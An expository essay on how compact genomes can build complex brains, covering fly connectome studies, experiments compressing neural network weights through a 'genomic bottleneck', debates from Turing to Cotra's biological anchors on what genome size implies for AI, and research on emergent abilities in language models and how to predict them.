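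Nearly all of the neurons' axons (outgoing fibres) switched to the new partner, which promotes courtship. The new partner then responded to the male pheromone, and the rewired males made courtship displays towards normal males far more often than normal males did towards them. Leaving out any one of the five changes made the rewiring less complete.

The tags work partly because earlier steps in development have limited each axon's search for its partner to a single path instead of the whole brain. The axon puts out several temporary branches as it grows, and the branches that touch the right partner become stable.

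### Where the labels come from

Cell division can give each neuron a distinct label, so the genome doesn't have to store them all. In an idealised embryo, one daughter cell switches on a new tag at each division and the other leaves it off. Repeating this rule for 34 rounds produces about 17 billion cells, each with its own combination of tags.

*Constructive connectomics* proposes a looser version of this idea. Daughter cells have similar gene activity to their parent, so cell division in the growing brain produces gradients, in which gene activity changes gradually from one place to another. Axons can follow these gradients over long distances. *Eigengene reveals invariant global spatial patterns across mouse and fish brain development* (2025) offers some support by showing that the main spatial pattern of gene activity stays the same throughout the development of the mouse brain and also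 appears in zebrafish larvae. A simple model of inheritance from parent cells can explain the pattern, but a model in which neighbouring cells signal to each other cannot.

Jigen Koike and colleagues looked for links between gradients and wiring across the whole mouse brain, using data on 763 genes and 213 brain regions. Nagoya University's *Scientists show genes give neurons a GPS* describes their method. PsyPost's *New computational tool decodes the molecular rules of brain connectivity* points out that the study found correlations without showing that the gradients cause the connections, and that the gene data came from adult mice, whereas most wiring happens in the embryo. Scientific Frontline's *A Gene-Encoded Blueprint Tells Growing Neurons Which Brain Regions to Connect With* (2026) therefore goes too far in presenting the result as evidence that "deterministic genetic designs" guide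 the wiring.

### Activity, pruning and learning

Neurons also fire spontaneously before an animal has seen anything. Neighbouring cells in the retina tend to fire together, and connections between cells that fire together tend to grow stronger. The brain therefore gets information about which cells are neighbours from the layout of the eye, so the genome doesn't have to list them.

*The molecular basis for the development of neural maps* (Wei, Tsigankov and Koulakov, 2013) combines molecular gradients with this kind of strengthening in a simple model. The model produced an orderly map from one set of neurons to another, as well as the patches, found in the visual systems of some animals, in which cells respond mainly to one eye. The gradients can set the direction of this pattern, and the gradients and activity together can set its spacing, so no gene has to describe the pattern itself.

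Developing brains also make more connections than they keep. The temporary branches in the fly are a small example, and mammals lose many synapses as they mature. Pruning means the genome can encode only rough instructions, because the brain can form many connections and keep those that work.

Learning supplies information that isn't in the genome. Rats have place cells, neurons that become active when the animal is in a particular place. A map of space appears when rat pups first explore outside the nest, so the tendency to form one is innate, but its content depends on where they go. Similarly, human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, but they have to learn which faces belong to their family. A complete list of an adult's synapses would include the results of all this learning, which the genome doesn't need to specify.

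### How much of the wiring is the same in every brain

If wiring comes from rules and chance, brains of the same species should share a general plan and differ in the details. Schlegel and colleagues checked this by sorting one fly's 139,255 neurons into 8,453 types and comparing them with part of a second fly's brain. The first brain had 53% of the connections between types found in the second. The left and right halves of the first brain matched only slightly better, at about 60%, even though both grew from the same genome.

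Strong connections, those with more than ten synapses, were much more consistent and reappeared over 90% of the time. They made up only 16% of the connections but contained about 79% of the synapses. Some of the disagreement about weak connections is measurement error, since single synapses are easy to miss. Even so, the results suggest that the genome reliably produces the main connections between cell types and leaves many of the weaker ones to chance.

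*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* also treats the cell type, rather than the individual neuron, as the basic unit that stays the same between flies. In one male, a visual neuron was missing on one side of the brain but present on the other. Such errors seem to affect fewer than 1% of neurons.

The number of cells can vary too. One of the flies that Schlegel and colleagues compared had about 2,600 Kenyon cells (neurons involved in learning smells) on each side of its brain, while the other had 1,917 on its one mapped side. One subtype accounted for most of the difference. In the fly with more of these cells, each took input from about six smell channels instead of nearly nine, and as a group they received about the same share of the input. A rule for sharing out inputs can handle any number of cells, whereas a fixed list of connections would not cover the extra ones.

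It is less clear how much the exact wiring matters. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) describes models that used only the fly's measured wiring and the geometry of its eye. Shuffling the connections while keeping their total length and the mix of short and long ones made the models only slightly less accurate. Some other shuffled networks did better than the fly's but needed far more wiring.

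*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) finds a similar division in the brain of a fly larva. The numbers and strengths of the connections largely account for the brain's overall response, but the exact wiring determines where particular inputs go. Neither study estimates, in bits, how much of the detail is useful.

### A generative model instead of a blueprint

Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, think the common comparison of the genome to a blueprint is misleading. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to one part of the building, but most traits depend on many genes, and most genetic variants affect several traits. A blueprint also doesn't explain how to build anything, and it leaves no room for the differences between genetically identical animals that grow up in nearly identical conditions. Mitchell and Cheney prefer to compare the genome to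 a recipe, which doesn't have to describe the chemistry of baking, but they find this comparison too vague to turn into a model.

"The Genomic Code" proposes that the genome encodes a generative model of the organism, similar to the neural networks that generate images. One such network, a variational autoencoder, might train on pictures of horses. Half of the network compresses each picture into a short set of numbers, and the other half expands the numbers back into a picture. After training, a new set of numbers produces a picture of a new horse. In the analogy, evolution does the compressing over many generations, DNA is the compressed form, and development expands it into an organism. Chance events in the embryo make each horse slightly different, but still recognisably a horse.

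Unlike the network, an embryo has to build its own decoder as it develops. The fertilised egg starts with proteins that switch on some genes, leading to new proteins and cell types that switch on other genes. Development also relies on the laws of physics, which the genome does not have to encode. For instance, the genome specifies a protein's sequence but does not have to specify how the protein folds.

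So a brain can contain more information than its genome without breaking the limit on what a fixed procedure can add, because the egg, chance and the environment also contribute information. De Domenico notes that the genome alone does not determine the brain's connections.

The analogy explains why development can tolerate so much noise and why changing one gene usually affects more than one trait, but it is still far from a working theory. Mitchell and Cheney leave open what form the compressed information takes and how evolution selects the particular genetic changes responsible for a success. An autoencoder can be trained by comparing each picture it produces with the original, while natural selection depends only on which animals leave more offspring.

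*Unveiling and Steering Connectome Organization with Interpretable Latent Variables* (2025) describes a model that uses a small number of variables to generate pieces of fly-like brain wiring with chosen characteristics. This is evidence that the wiring can be compressed, but the variables come from the wiring diagram, so they don't show how DNA encodes it.

### Testing the bottleneck in artificial networks

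Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small set of rules can produce a network that works before it has learned anything. They used a large artificial neural network, representing the brain, to perform a task, and a small one, representing the genome, to generate the large one's weights.

Every unit in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros. To set the weight between each pair of connected units, the researchers feed both labels into the small network, which outputs the weight. The small network has far fewer weights than the large one, so it cannot memorise all the large network's weights and has to find patterns in them.

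Training alternates between the two networks. The large network trains on the task for a while. The small network then learns to reproduce the large one's weights as closely as it can, and the weights it generates become the large network's new starting point. For the image tasks, the researchers repeated this cycle 500 times.

They began with handwritten digits. The large network had 636,010 weights and other adjustable numbers, and the small one had 1,973, which is 322 times fewer. When the small network generated the large one's weights, the large network recognised 94% of new digits without further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for one with random weights. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, the score fell to chance, so the small network had learned where the weights belong as well as which values are common.

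They then used CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats and aeroplanes:

| Task | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

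The method also worked for reinforcement learning. In the Atari game BeamRider, a network compressed 492-fold started out playing almost as well as a trained one, and performance stayed high up to about 3,500-fold compression. Results for Space Invaders were similar.

In HalfCheetah, a simulated animal has to run as fast as it can. Compression was only 4.9-fold here, but the animal ran well from the first attempt. Ordinary training often led to odd solutions, such as tumbling or sliding upside down, which scored well but were not really running. The compressed networks learned only conventional running. When the researchers increased gravity by half, the compressed networks also did poorly at first, but they adapted much faster than uncompressed networks that had trained under normal gravity.

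### Whether compression keeps what is general

Shuvaev and colleagues hoped that compression would keep the features that are useful for many tasks and discard the rest. The evidence is mixed. They retrained networks that had been trained on CIFAR-10 to read house numbers in street photographs. Starting from the compressed version worked as well as starting from all the original weights, though it carried over 92 times fewer values. Both starting points cut the training time from about 20 passes through the data to one.

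When only the first layer was transferred, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in about 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy of the original weights. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch, probably because those layers deal with the specific categories in CIFAR-10.

Transfer from handwritten digits to pictures of clothing failed. The network learned slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights. The researchers suspect that digits are too simple a task to teach a network anything general about images. That explanation is plausible, and it implies that a bottleneck produces general features only when the original task requires them.

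### What the experiments leave open

The small network only learns to reproduce weights that ordinary training has already improved, so it does not have to find a way to do the task. Animals cannot pass on what they learn in this way. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their procedure Lamarckian and biologically unrealistic, though they think its overall effect resembles Darwinian evolution. Both networks also learn by gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. Evolution has no such calculation and works by trying out variants.

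Evolutionary search can find rules of this kind, at least on a small scale. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) discusses work by Christoph Stöckl, Dominik Lang and Wolfgang Maass, who evolved the connection probabilities between neuron types and obtained networks with innate abilities.

Compression gave the CIFAR-10 networks a higher starting score on the original task but did not speed up their learning. From that score, they improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached it.

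The compression was also far smaller than the brain seems to require. The best result was about 3,500-fold, while the genome is around 500,000 times smaller than a list of the cortex's connections. Shuvaev and colleagues reply that their method should scale well, because the labels lengthen slowly as the network grows. Labels for 10^10 neurons need only 34 binary digits. But this sets only a minimum size for the small network, and doesn't show that one so small could generate a capable brain. The small network is also given the labels, whereas an embryo has to produce them.

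Artificial networks may be easy to compress for reasons unrelated to genomes. Researchers can often delete 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. In the model from *Complex Computation from Developmental Priors* (Barabási and Beynon, 2021), each unit has a set of active genes, and the weight between two units depends on how those genes interact. The study provides a useful check because Barabási and Beynon trained these rules directly on the digits instead of copying a trained network.

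When each gene was most active around one point and less active farther away, the rules reached over 80% accuracy with 4,000-fold compression. But Barabási and Beynon also tried a non-biological method, which adjusts a few numbers and turns them into weights with a fixed random recipe. On the larger of their two networks, it did about as well as the genetic rules with the same number of adjustable numbers. Much of the compression on this task therefore seems to come from digits being easy to recognise, and less from anything special about genetic rules.

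## What the size of the genome implies for artificial intelligence

If 775 megabytes of DNA can build a brain that learns languages and does physics, a program of similar length might be able to do the same on a computer. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The human genome can hold at most 775 megabytes.
2. Only part of it concerns the brain.
3. Given ordinary experience, the brain it builds becomes generally intelligent.
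4. A computer can replace everything else the genome needs, such as the egg cell and its chemistry, with something that is also short.
5. So a short program plus experience can be enough for general intelligence.

People who make this argument tend to leave out the step about the egg cell, which is where it is weakest.

### Turing's child machine

Turing had a similar idea in 1950. He guessed that a machine would need about 10^9 bits of storage to pass for a person in typed conversation. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people could fill the storage in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method, so he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism would be small enough to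 program easily.

Turing thought nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to teach one, change it and see whether the changed version learned better. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that fixes it.

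Around 2000, Yudkowsky used the name "seed AI" for an initial program, written by people, that then improves its own design. Such a program takes the place of Turing's experimenter. The genome is no precedent for this, because a child learns a great deal but doesn't redesign the genes that built its brain. A small genome is therefore at most evidence that a child machine could work.

### Kurzweil's million lines

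In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that the genome contains only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. In a similar calculation in 2010, he said that 800 megabytes of DNA compress to 50, and that half of that, 25 megabytes or about a million lines of code, is for the brain.

The compression step is doubtful. Specialised programs that compress human DNA without losing information still need about 1.6 bits per base pair, which leaves roughly 600 megabytes. But 50 megabytes is a reasonable estimate of how much of the genome matters, since comparisons between mammals suggest that natural selection preserves only about 8% of human DNA, or some 60 megabytes. Assigning half of that to the brain is a guess, and one that is hard to improve because many genes the brain needs are also used elsewhere in the body. Still, the argument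 doesn't depend on the exact figure, since plenty of ordinary software is larger than the entire uncompressed genome, which is 775 megabytes.

### The cell that reads the genome

The biologist PZ Myers objected in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the brain's design is not in the genome. The genome contains molecular tools and some conditional logic for using them, and the brain develops as billions of cells respond to each other and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps control cell growth. Researchers needed experiments to learn that it activates one group of proteins and inhibits another, because they couldn't work this out from its sequence.

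Myers predicted that in 2020 nobody would be able to give a computer an unknown protein's sequence and get back a complete description of its functions. He was right, although by the end of that year DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins accurately, a step Myers had listed as unsolved.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome and had meant only that the brain's design is simpler than people think. He added that the brain is highly repetitive, with the cerebellum repeating a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) answered that the information in a seed does not limit the complexity of a process that keeps taking in more information. You can't count the transistors in an Intel processor and conclude that the games it runs must be simple, and a perfect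 emulator of the processor would not include the games.

Myers is right about the adult brain, but programmers wrote the games, while the corresponding information in a brain comes largely from experience, which the argument already includes. He also pointed out that each pyramidal neuron (a common type in the cortex) is unique in ways the genome does not specify. A computer can use random numbers if those differences come from chance, and it can learn if they come from learning.

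His point about the cell is harder to answer. A program written in one language may need an interpreter to run in another, and the genome's interpreter is an egg cell that obeys the laws of physics. The egg probably adds little inherited information, since the mother's genome directed most of its construction, and the laws of physics can be stated briefly. So a program that simulated the egg molecule by molecule might not be much longer than the genome, but it would take impractically long to run.

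The small genome is therefore evidence that a short program for intelligence exists, though it may take very long to run. Engineers need a program that is both short and fast enough to use. They can write a learning algorithm directly instead of simulating an embryo's development, but the size of the genome puts no upper limit on how much code that algorithm needs.

### How much is inborn

Zador argued in 2019 that most animal brains already have considerable structure at birth, unlike the mostly blank notebook to which Turing compared a child's brain. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador also considers two species that reach the same level of ability as adults, one born with 98% of that ability and the other with 50%, which needs a month of learning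 to catch up. Other things being equal, the first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive and its generations are shorter.

Shuvaev and colleagues simulated this kind of competition with their digit-reading networks, making survival depend on accuracy. Over several dozen generations, individuals born with the compressed network's abilities replaced all those that had to learn everything. The model does not explain why young mammals are helpless for so long. Zador argues that learning is worthwhile when it leads to better adult performance. For example, an animal may be born with a tendency to look for trees but must learn where the local fruit grows.

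Zador therefore argues that training an artificial network corresponds to evolution and learning combined. One image system he mentions trained on more than 10 million questions with answers. To get that many, a child would have to ask a question every second for about four months without sleeping. Zador suggests that training on labelled examples, usually called "supervised learning", could just as well be called "supervised evolution".

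Whatever is inborn already has to fit in the genome, so this does not make the program longer, but it does make it look harder to write. The genome may contain tens of megabytes of specific mechanisms that evolution tested on quadrillions of animals, and people can't expect to produce the equivalent by thinking of one good learning rule.

Some of those mechanisms may be irrelevant to AI. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes notes that an artificial system has no heart rate to regulate and needs no instinctive reaction to spiders. An essay in Asterisk describes Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, and suggests that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions (measures of error) that train different parts of the cortex. Nobody knows whether the learning subsystem is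 simple and works with almost any cost function. If it is, people could write it and supply their own cost functions, but if it needs the evolved ones, they would have to rediscover those too.

Zador also thought that AI should aim to match a mouse first, since human brains seem to use no fundamentally new principles. He believed that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities. Language models have since become good at mathematics and programming, though no one first built an AI that could match a mouse.

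### What corresponds to what

People compare the genome to two different parts of an AI system. Byrnes compares it to the code that engineers write. In his comparison, a lifetime of learning corresponds to training, and the engineers take the place of evolution. Others compare evolution to training, so the genome corresponds to the weights.

The weights and data in the table are from Llama 3.1 405B, an open language model that Meta released in 2024. The code is a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains GPT-2, a much smaller model, in about 1,000 lines of C. Code for a model of Llama's size is longer, partly because it has to coordinate thousands of chips.

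| Item | Approximate size | Counterpart if the genome is code | Counterpart if evolution is training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | At most 775 megabytes | Training code | Weights |
| List of an adult cortex's connections | At most 267 terabytes | Weights | What a model picks up while in use |
| Training code | 50 kilobytes | Genome | Mutation and selection |
| Weights | 810 gigabytes | Adult connections | Genome |
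| Training data | 60 terabytes | One lifetime's experience | The experience of all ancestors |

If the genome is code, it is up to 15,000 times longer than Karpathy's program, so it could hold much that the program lacks. If it corresponds to the weights, it is about a thousandth the size of Llama's. In Zador's view, the weights correspond to the adult brain, and the training data to the combined experience of the ancestors and the individual. An ordinary language model then has no counterpart to the genome, because nothing forces what it learns through a small bottleneck.

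Byrnes also points out that people keep learning while they think, and that a person who couldn't would be like an amnesiac. GPT-3's weights, by contrast, stay fixed while it answers a question, so it can only use what is in its input and what it learned in training.

### Finding the program

A program can be short and still be very hard to find. There are 2^(200 million) possible programs of 25 megabytes, and almost all of them do nothing useful.

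In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. At her central estimate of 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 32 years. According to Epoch AI, she estimated evolution's total since the first neurons at about 10^41 operations, assuming that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm. She raised the lifetime figure to 10^28, partly because engineers tend to be less efficient than nature, but evolution's total was still ten trillion times higher.

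The evolutionary figure may underestimate what repeating evolution would take. It counts the animals' nervous systems but not the environment they evolved in, which a simulation would also have to include. Evolution may also have failed to produce intelligence on a great many other planets. Our own case doesn't show how often it succeeds, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it did.

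But as Turing said, people don't have to search as evolution did. Byrnes gives the example of the Wright brothers, who studied soaring birds rather than breeding generations of random machines. He thinks learning algorithms are especially suitable for people to design, because they rest on fairly simple principles and take too much computation to run millions of times in an automated search. An image recogniser, by contrast, takes little computation to run but has to capture a great many details about what things look like. He therefore thinks people will write the learning algorithm and leave the details to training. He concedes that GPT-3's trained network is in some sense a learning algorithm found by automated search, but doubts that this kind of algorithm is enough for general intelligence.

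Kurzweil thought that a huge evolutionary algorithm would get stuck on mediocre solutions, and he wanted to copy the methods of hundreds of brain regions instead. Language models were not developed that way, so he could be right about the size of the design and still wrong about how people would arrive at it.

### Childhood and culture

A child's brain also gets a lot of data. A human retina sends roughly 10 million bits a second, so a child who is awake for twelve hours a day receives about 80 terabytes from one eye by the age of four. That is more than Llama's training text, though much of it is repetitive. Computers can be trained on video too, and sight does not seem essential. Turing cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from the age of nineteen months, as proof that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate with each other.

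Culture is a more serious qualification. People who lived 50,000 years ago had nearly the same genome but no writing or algebra, so a genome and one person's experience of nature are not enough to produce a physicist. Byrnes describes early culture as a chicken-and-egg problem, because people had no reason to share ideas unless others were already listening, or to listen unless others were already sharing. AI developers avoid this problem by training a system on existing books, but that does not show that the system could have produced the books itself. Human groups did produce them, over thousands of years and with only small changes to their genomes, so many learners built from short programs can together get well beyond what they inherit.

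### The genome as a parameter count

Cotra used the genome in one of six ways of estimating the training cost. Her formula was

training operations = F × H × KP^α,

where F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon, roughly how many subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change made the model better. KP^α is the number of horizons needed to train P parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers), with K and α estimated from theory and experiments.

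For the "genome anchor", P is the number of bytes in the genome, a little under a billion. H is several years, because evolution gets feedback on a gene only after an animal has lived with it. Cotra estimated F at 10^16. Multiplying that by a horizon of about three years (10^8 seconds) and by a billion horizons would give 10^33 operations, which was also her median for this anchor. She gave the anchor a weight of only 10%.

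A genome-sized model would perform about 10 million operations per parameter every subjective second, far more than the 0.1 to 1,000 Cotra expected from ordinary networks, so her main estimates used about 3 × 10^14 parameters instead. The closest thing to a genome-sized model is a small network that generates a large one's weights, as in the compression experiments.

Cotra's overall forecast put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050, which now looks too late. In February 2026 the writer Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and traced most of the error to algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed. Cotra had assumed gains of about 30% a year, while later data showed about 200%. With growth in computing power included, the forecast implied a 3.6-fold improvement each year, and the actual figure was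 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to about 600-fold and 140,000-fold.

None of this tests the genome anchor itself. Alexander found that the forecast would barely have changed if it had used only the most plausible anchor, which is based on the brain's computing power and a horizon of hours to days. The largest language models of known size have several hundred billion to a few trillion parameters, far more than in the genome anchor and far fewer than in Cotra's main estimate.

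### What the genome still has to offer

Trained language models are now better evidence than the genome that a short program can lead to wide-ranging abilities, because their code is also short and it runs on existing computers. But they need far more language than people do. A child hears at most about 100 million words by the early teens, less than a hundred-thousandth of what Llama trained on.

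So general intelligence can develop from much less language, and all the inherited information this depends on, including whatever evolved in earlier animals, probably takes up little more than 775 megabytes. A machine that needs similarly little language and built-in information therefore looks possible. But nobody can tell from the size of the genome how such a machine would learn, how long it would take to invent, or whether its program would run fast enough to be useful.

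## Abilities that appear as neural networks are trained and enlarged

Developers train a language model only to give a high probability to the token that comes next. People wrote the training text while adding up bills, translating letters and fixing programs, so a model that can do some of this work predicts the text better. Suppose a passage contains "347 plus 286 makes". A model that spreads its probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to 999 incurs a penalty of about 10 bits, while one that can add incurs almost none. Training therefore favours the ability to add, even though addition is not part of the training objective.

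Copying is a simpler and better understood example. If a text contains "Mrs Abernathy", "Abernathy" is a good guess the next time "Mrs" comes up. A transformer makes this guess with attention heads, the parts of the network that control which earlier tokens each token draws information from. One head marks each token with the token that came before it. A later head, called an induction head, finds the earlier token marked with the current token and copies it. Together, the two heads can continue a repeated sequence even if it is nonsense that never appeared in training. They also seem to help models such as GPT-3 pick up a task from a few examples. Developers specify how models learn without specifying what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

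### Abilities missing from smaller models

A model's average loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computing power, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Performance on some individual tasks seemed to jump instead. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with up to about 6 billion parameters got at most 1% of the sums right, while the version with 13 billion got 8% and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The paper compares this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than on average over a season. Any one task is such a small part of what a model predicts that performance on it can change abruptly while the average loss barely moves.

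Later that year Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Such an ability is mainly unpredicted, since extrapolating from the small models' flat results would suggest that large models lack it too. They also noted that developers had not explicitly included the tasks in training, so the abilities were untargeted too. They and others collected 137 examples. For instance, asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step helped with maths problems only in models of around 100 billion parameters.

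One of their cases shows how easily people misread scores that don't improve as models grow. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design, then scored above chance. But Wei and colleagues did not think an ability requires a fixed model size, and they expected better training data to make some abilities appear in smaller models.

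### Whether the scoring creates the jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L symbols, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then the chance that the whole answer is right is p^L. For five symbols:

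| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The first and last columns change in equal steps, while the middle one rises from almost no successes to success more than half the time. The effect is stronger for longer answers. The symbols in a real sum are not independent, because a carrying mistake can make the next digit wrong too, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the formula roughly matched GPT-3's results.

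"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) reports that GPT-3's results on multiplication and addition problems improved smoothly with model size when scored by the number of wrong symbols. Even the small models did better than chance when given more problems, which a test with 100 questions could miss because it cannot distinguish an accuracy of 0.1% from zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The paper also shows that simple image networks appear to improve suddenly with size if a reconstructed picture counts as a success only when its error is below a cut-off.

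Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation in 2022. On six tasks, they found that the loss was already improving at model sizes where accuracy was still close to chance, but they couldn't predict from this the size at which accuracy would rise. They also pointed out that jumps occur on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice with no steps to earn partial credit. However, a multiple-choice score can still fail to reflect progress. If a model raises its probability for the right option from 10% to 40% but assigns 45% to another option, its score doesn't change.

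*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests this by measuring the probability that models assign to the right answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, that probability still began to rise sharply once training loss fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* adds that counting wrong symbols is a strange way to measure arithmetic, since a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one symbol wrong but is off by 7,000.

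The survey also describes contrary evidence from Sun and Wang, who analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones and found no sharp transition with size on any of the benchmarks. This is good evidence that size alone does not set a universal threshold. But it is weaker evidence about any one family of models, because an average over families that jump at different sizes will look gradual even if every family jumps.

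Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about many of the original examples, including addition. Their explanation weakens the claim that nobody could have predicted the change. The ability is still just as real, since somebody who needs a correct sum has little use for a model that is right 3% of the time but may have some use for one that is right 59% of the time.

### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

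Both sides of this dispute usually worked with one model of each size, because training a large model many times is too expensive. Instead, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers of each size. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then had to add 40-digit numbers.

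At many sizes, the runs split into those that could do this and those that could not, with few in between. The chance of success rose gradually with size, so someone who trained one model at each size could see a sudden jump because one run failed and the run at the next size succeeded. With other seeds, the same experiment gave a fairly smooth curve. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring did not cause it. Successful runs also had a real minimum size. They appeared abruptly at three layers or at two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

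Zhao and colleagues ran a version that needed less computation, using a real language model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights and trained it further, 80 times for each mixture of data. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to zero, which is worse than guessing, because they did not answer in the required format. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored at least around 25%, the score expected from guessing. Part of the apparent jump in knowledge on this test therefore comes from the model learning to reply with a letter.

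In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when abilities appear during training. They tested saved copies of Pythia, a family of open models, on continuing a repeated sequence, using five model sizes and ten seeds per size. Every run at the two largest sizes learned the task, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between runs.

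In each case, the probability of the correct answer rose sharply just as a few attention heads began to focus consistently on the right tokens. The researchers then copied only these attention patterns into the version of the model saved just before the jump, which recovered most of the missing ability because the rest of the network could already do its part.

An artificial task helps explain why such patterns form so suddenly. The model receives 16 random bits and must report whether a particular three of them contain an odd or even number of ones. Knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help, so the model's performance improves little as it gets closer to the right pattern. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the right bits, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. The survey describes a similar feedback loop in which the network's other weights must improve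 before attention can sharpen, and sharper attention then speeds up their improvement.

### Predicting the next ability

Training loss is one way to predict a model's abilities. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture, provided that they had the same training data. This relationship can fail badly if the data changes. The survey describes two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one trained further on Basque alone and the other on Basque with 20% English. Both came to predict Basque text about equally well, but only the second improved sharply on Basque tests, gaining eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000. The first had quickly lost its ability to learn from examples in its input, which did not show in the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) likewise finds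 that realistic changes to the data, the task or the experimental set-up can break a prediction.

Another method is to give small models extra training on the task itself, known as fine-tuning. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that this makes the jump happen in weaker models, and in even weaker ones with more fine-tuning data. They measured this shift with different amounts of data and used the results to estimate where the jump would happen without fine-tuning. In some cases they could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

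van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got much further by giving the models hints. A small model that scores zero on a set of problems may solve some of them if it can read part of a worked solution, and its score rises smoothly as it sees more. In simplified form, they fit the law

accuracy = σ(aC + bH + c),

where C is the base-10 logarithm of the computing power that went into training, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Help therefore acts like extra computing power. If a were 2 and b were 6, raising H from 0 to 0.5 would add 3 to the sum, the same as raising C by 1.5, which is about 32 times as much computing power. Once the researchers have estimated a, b and c from small models with hints, they set H to zero to predict how a large model will do without any.

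Researchers gave hints to small models trained with up to 10^20 operations and used their results on a set of school maths problems to predict the score of a model trained with 10^23. The hints came from a stronger model that was given the solution and influenced the small model's choice of each token. The prediction was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%, while a standard scaling law based on the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and harder tests, hints cut the typical prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

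Researchers can also predict when an ability will appear within a single training run. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for when induction heads form, based on how much text the model processes at a time. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted the remaining differences in timing between random seeds in small transformers by watching for the head that marks each token with the one before it. This head gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training run. But when Howe designed an artificial language in which the same head was useful for something else, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction could not develop. The false alarms disappeared when Howe also required an early improvement in copying.

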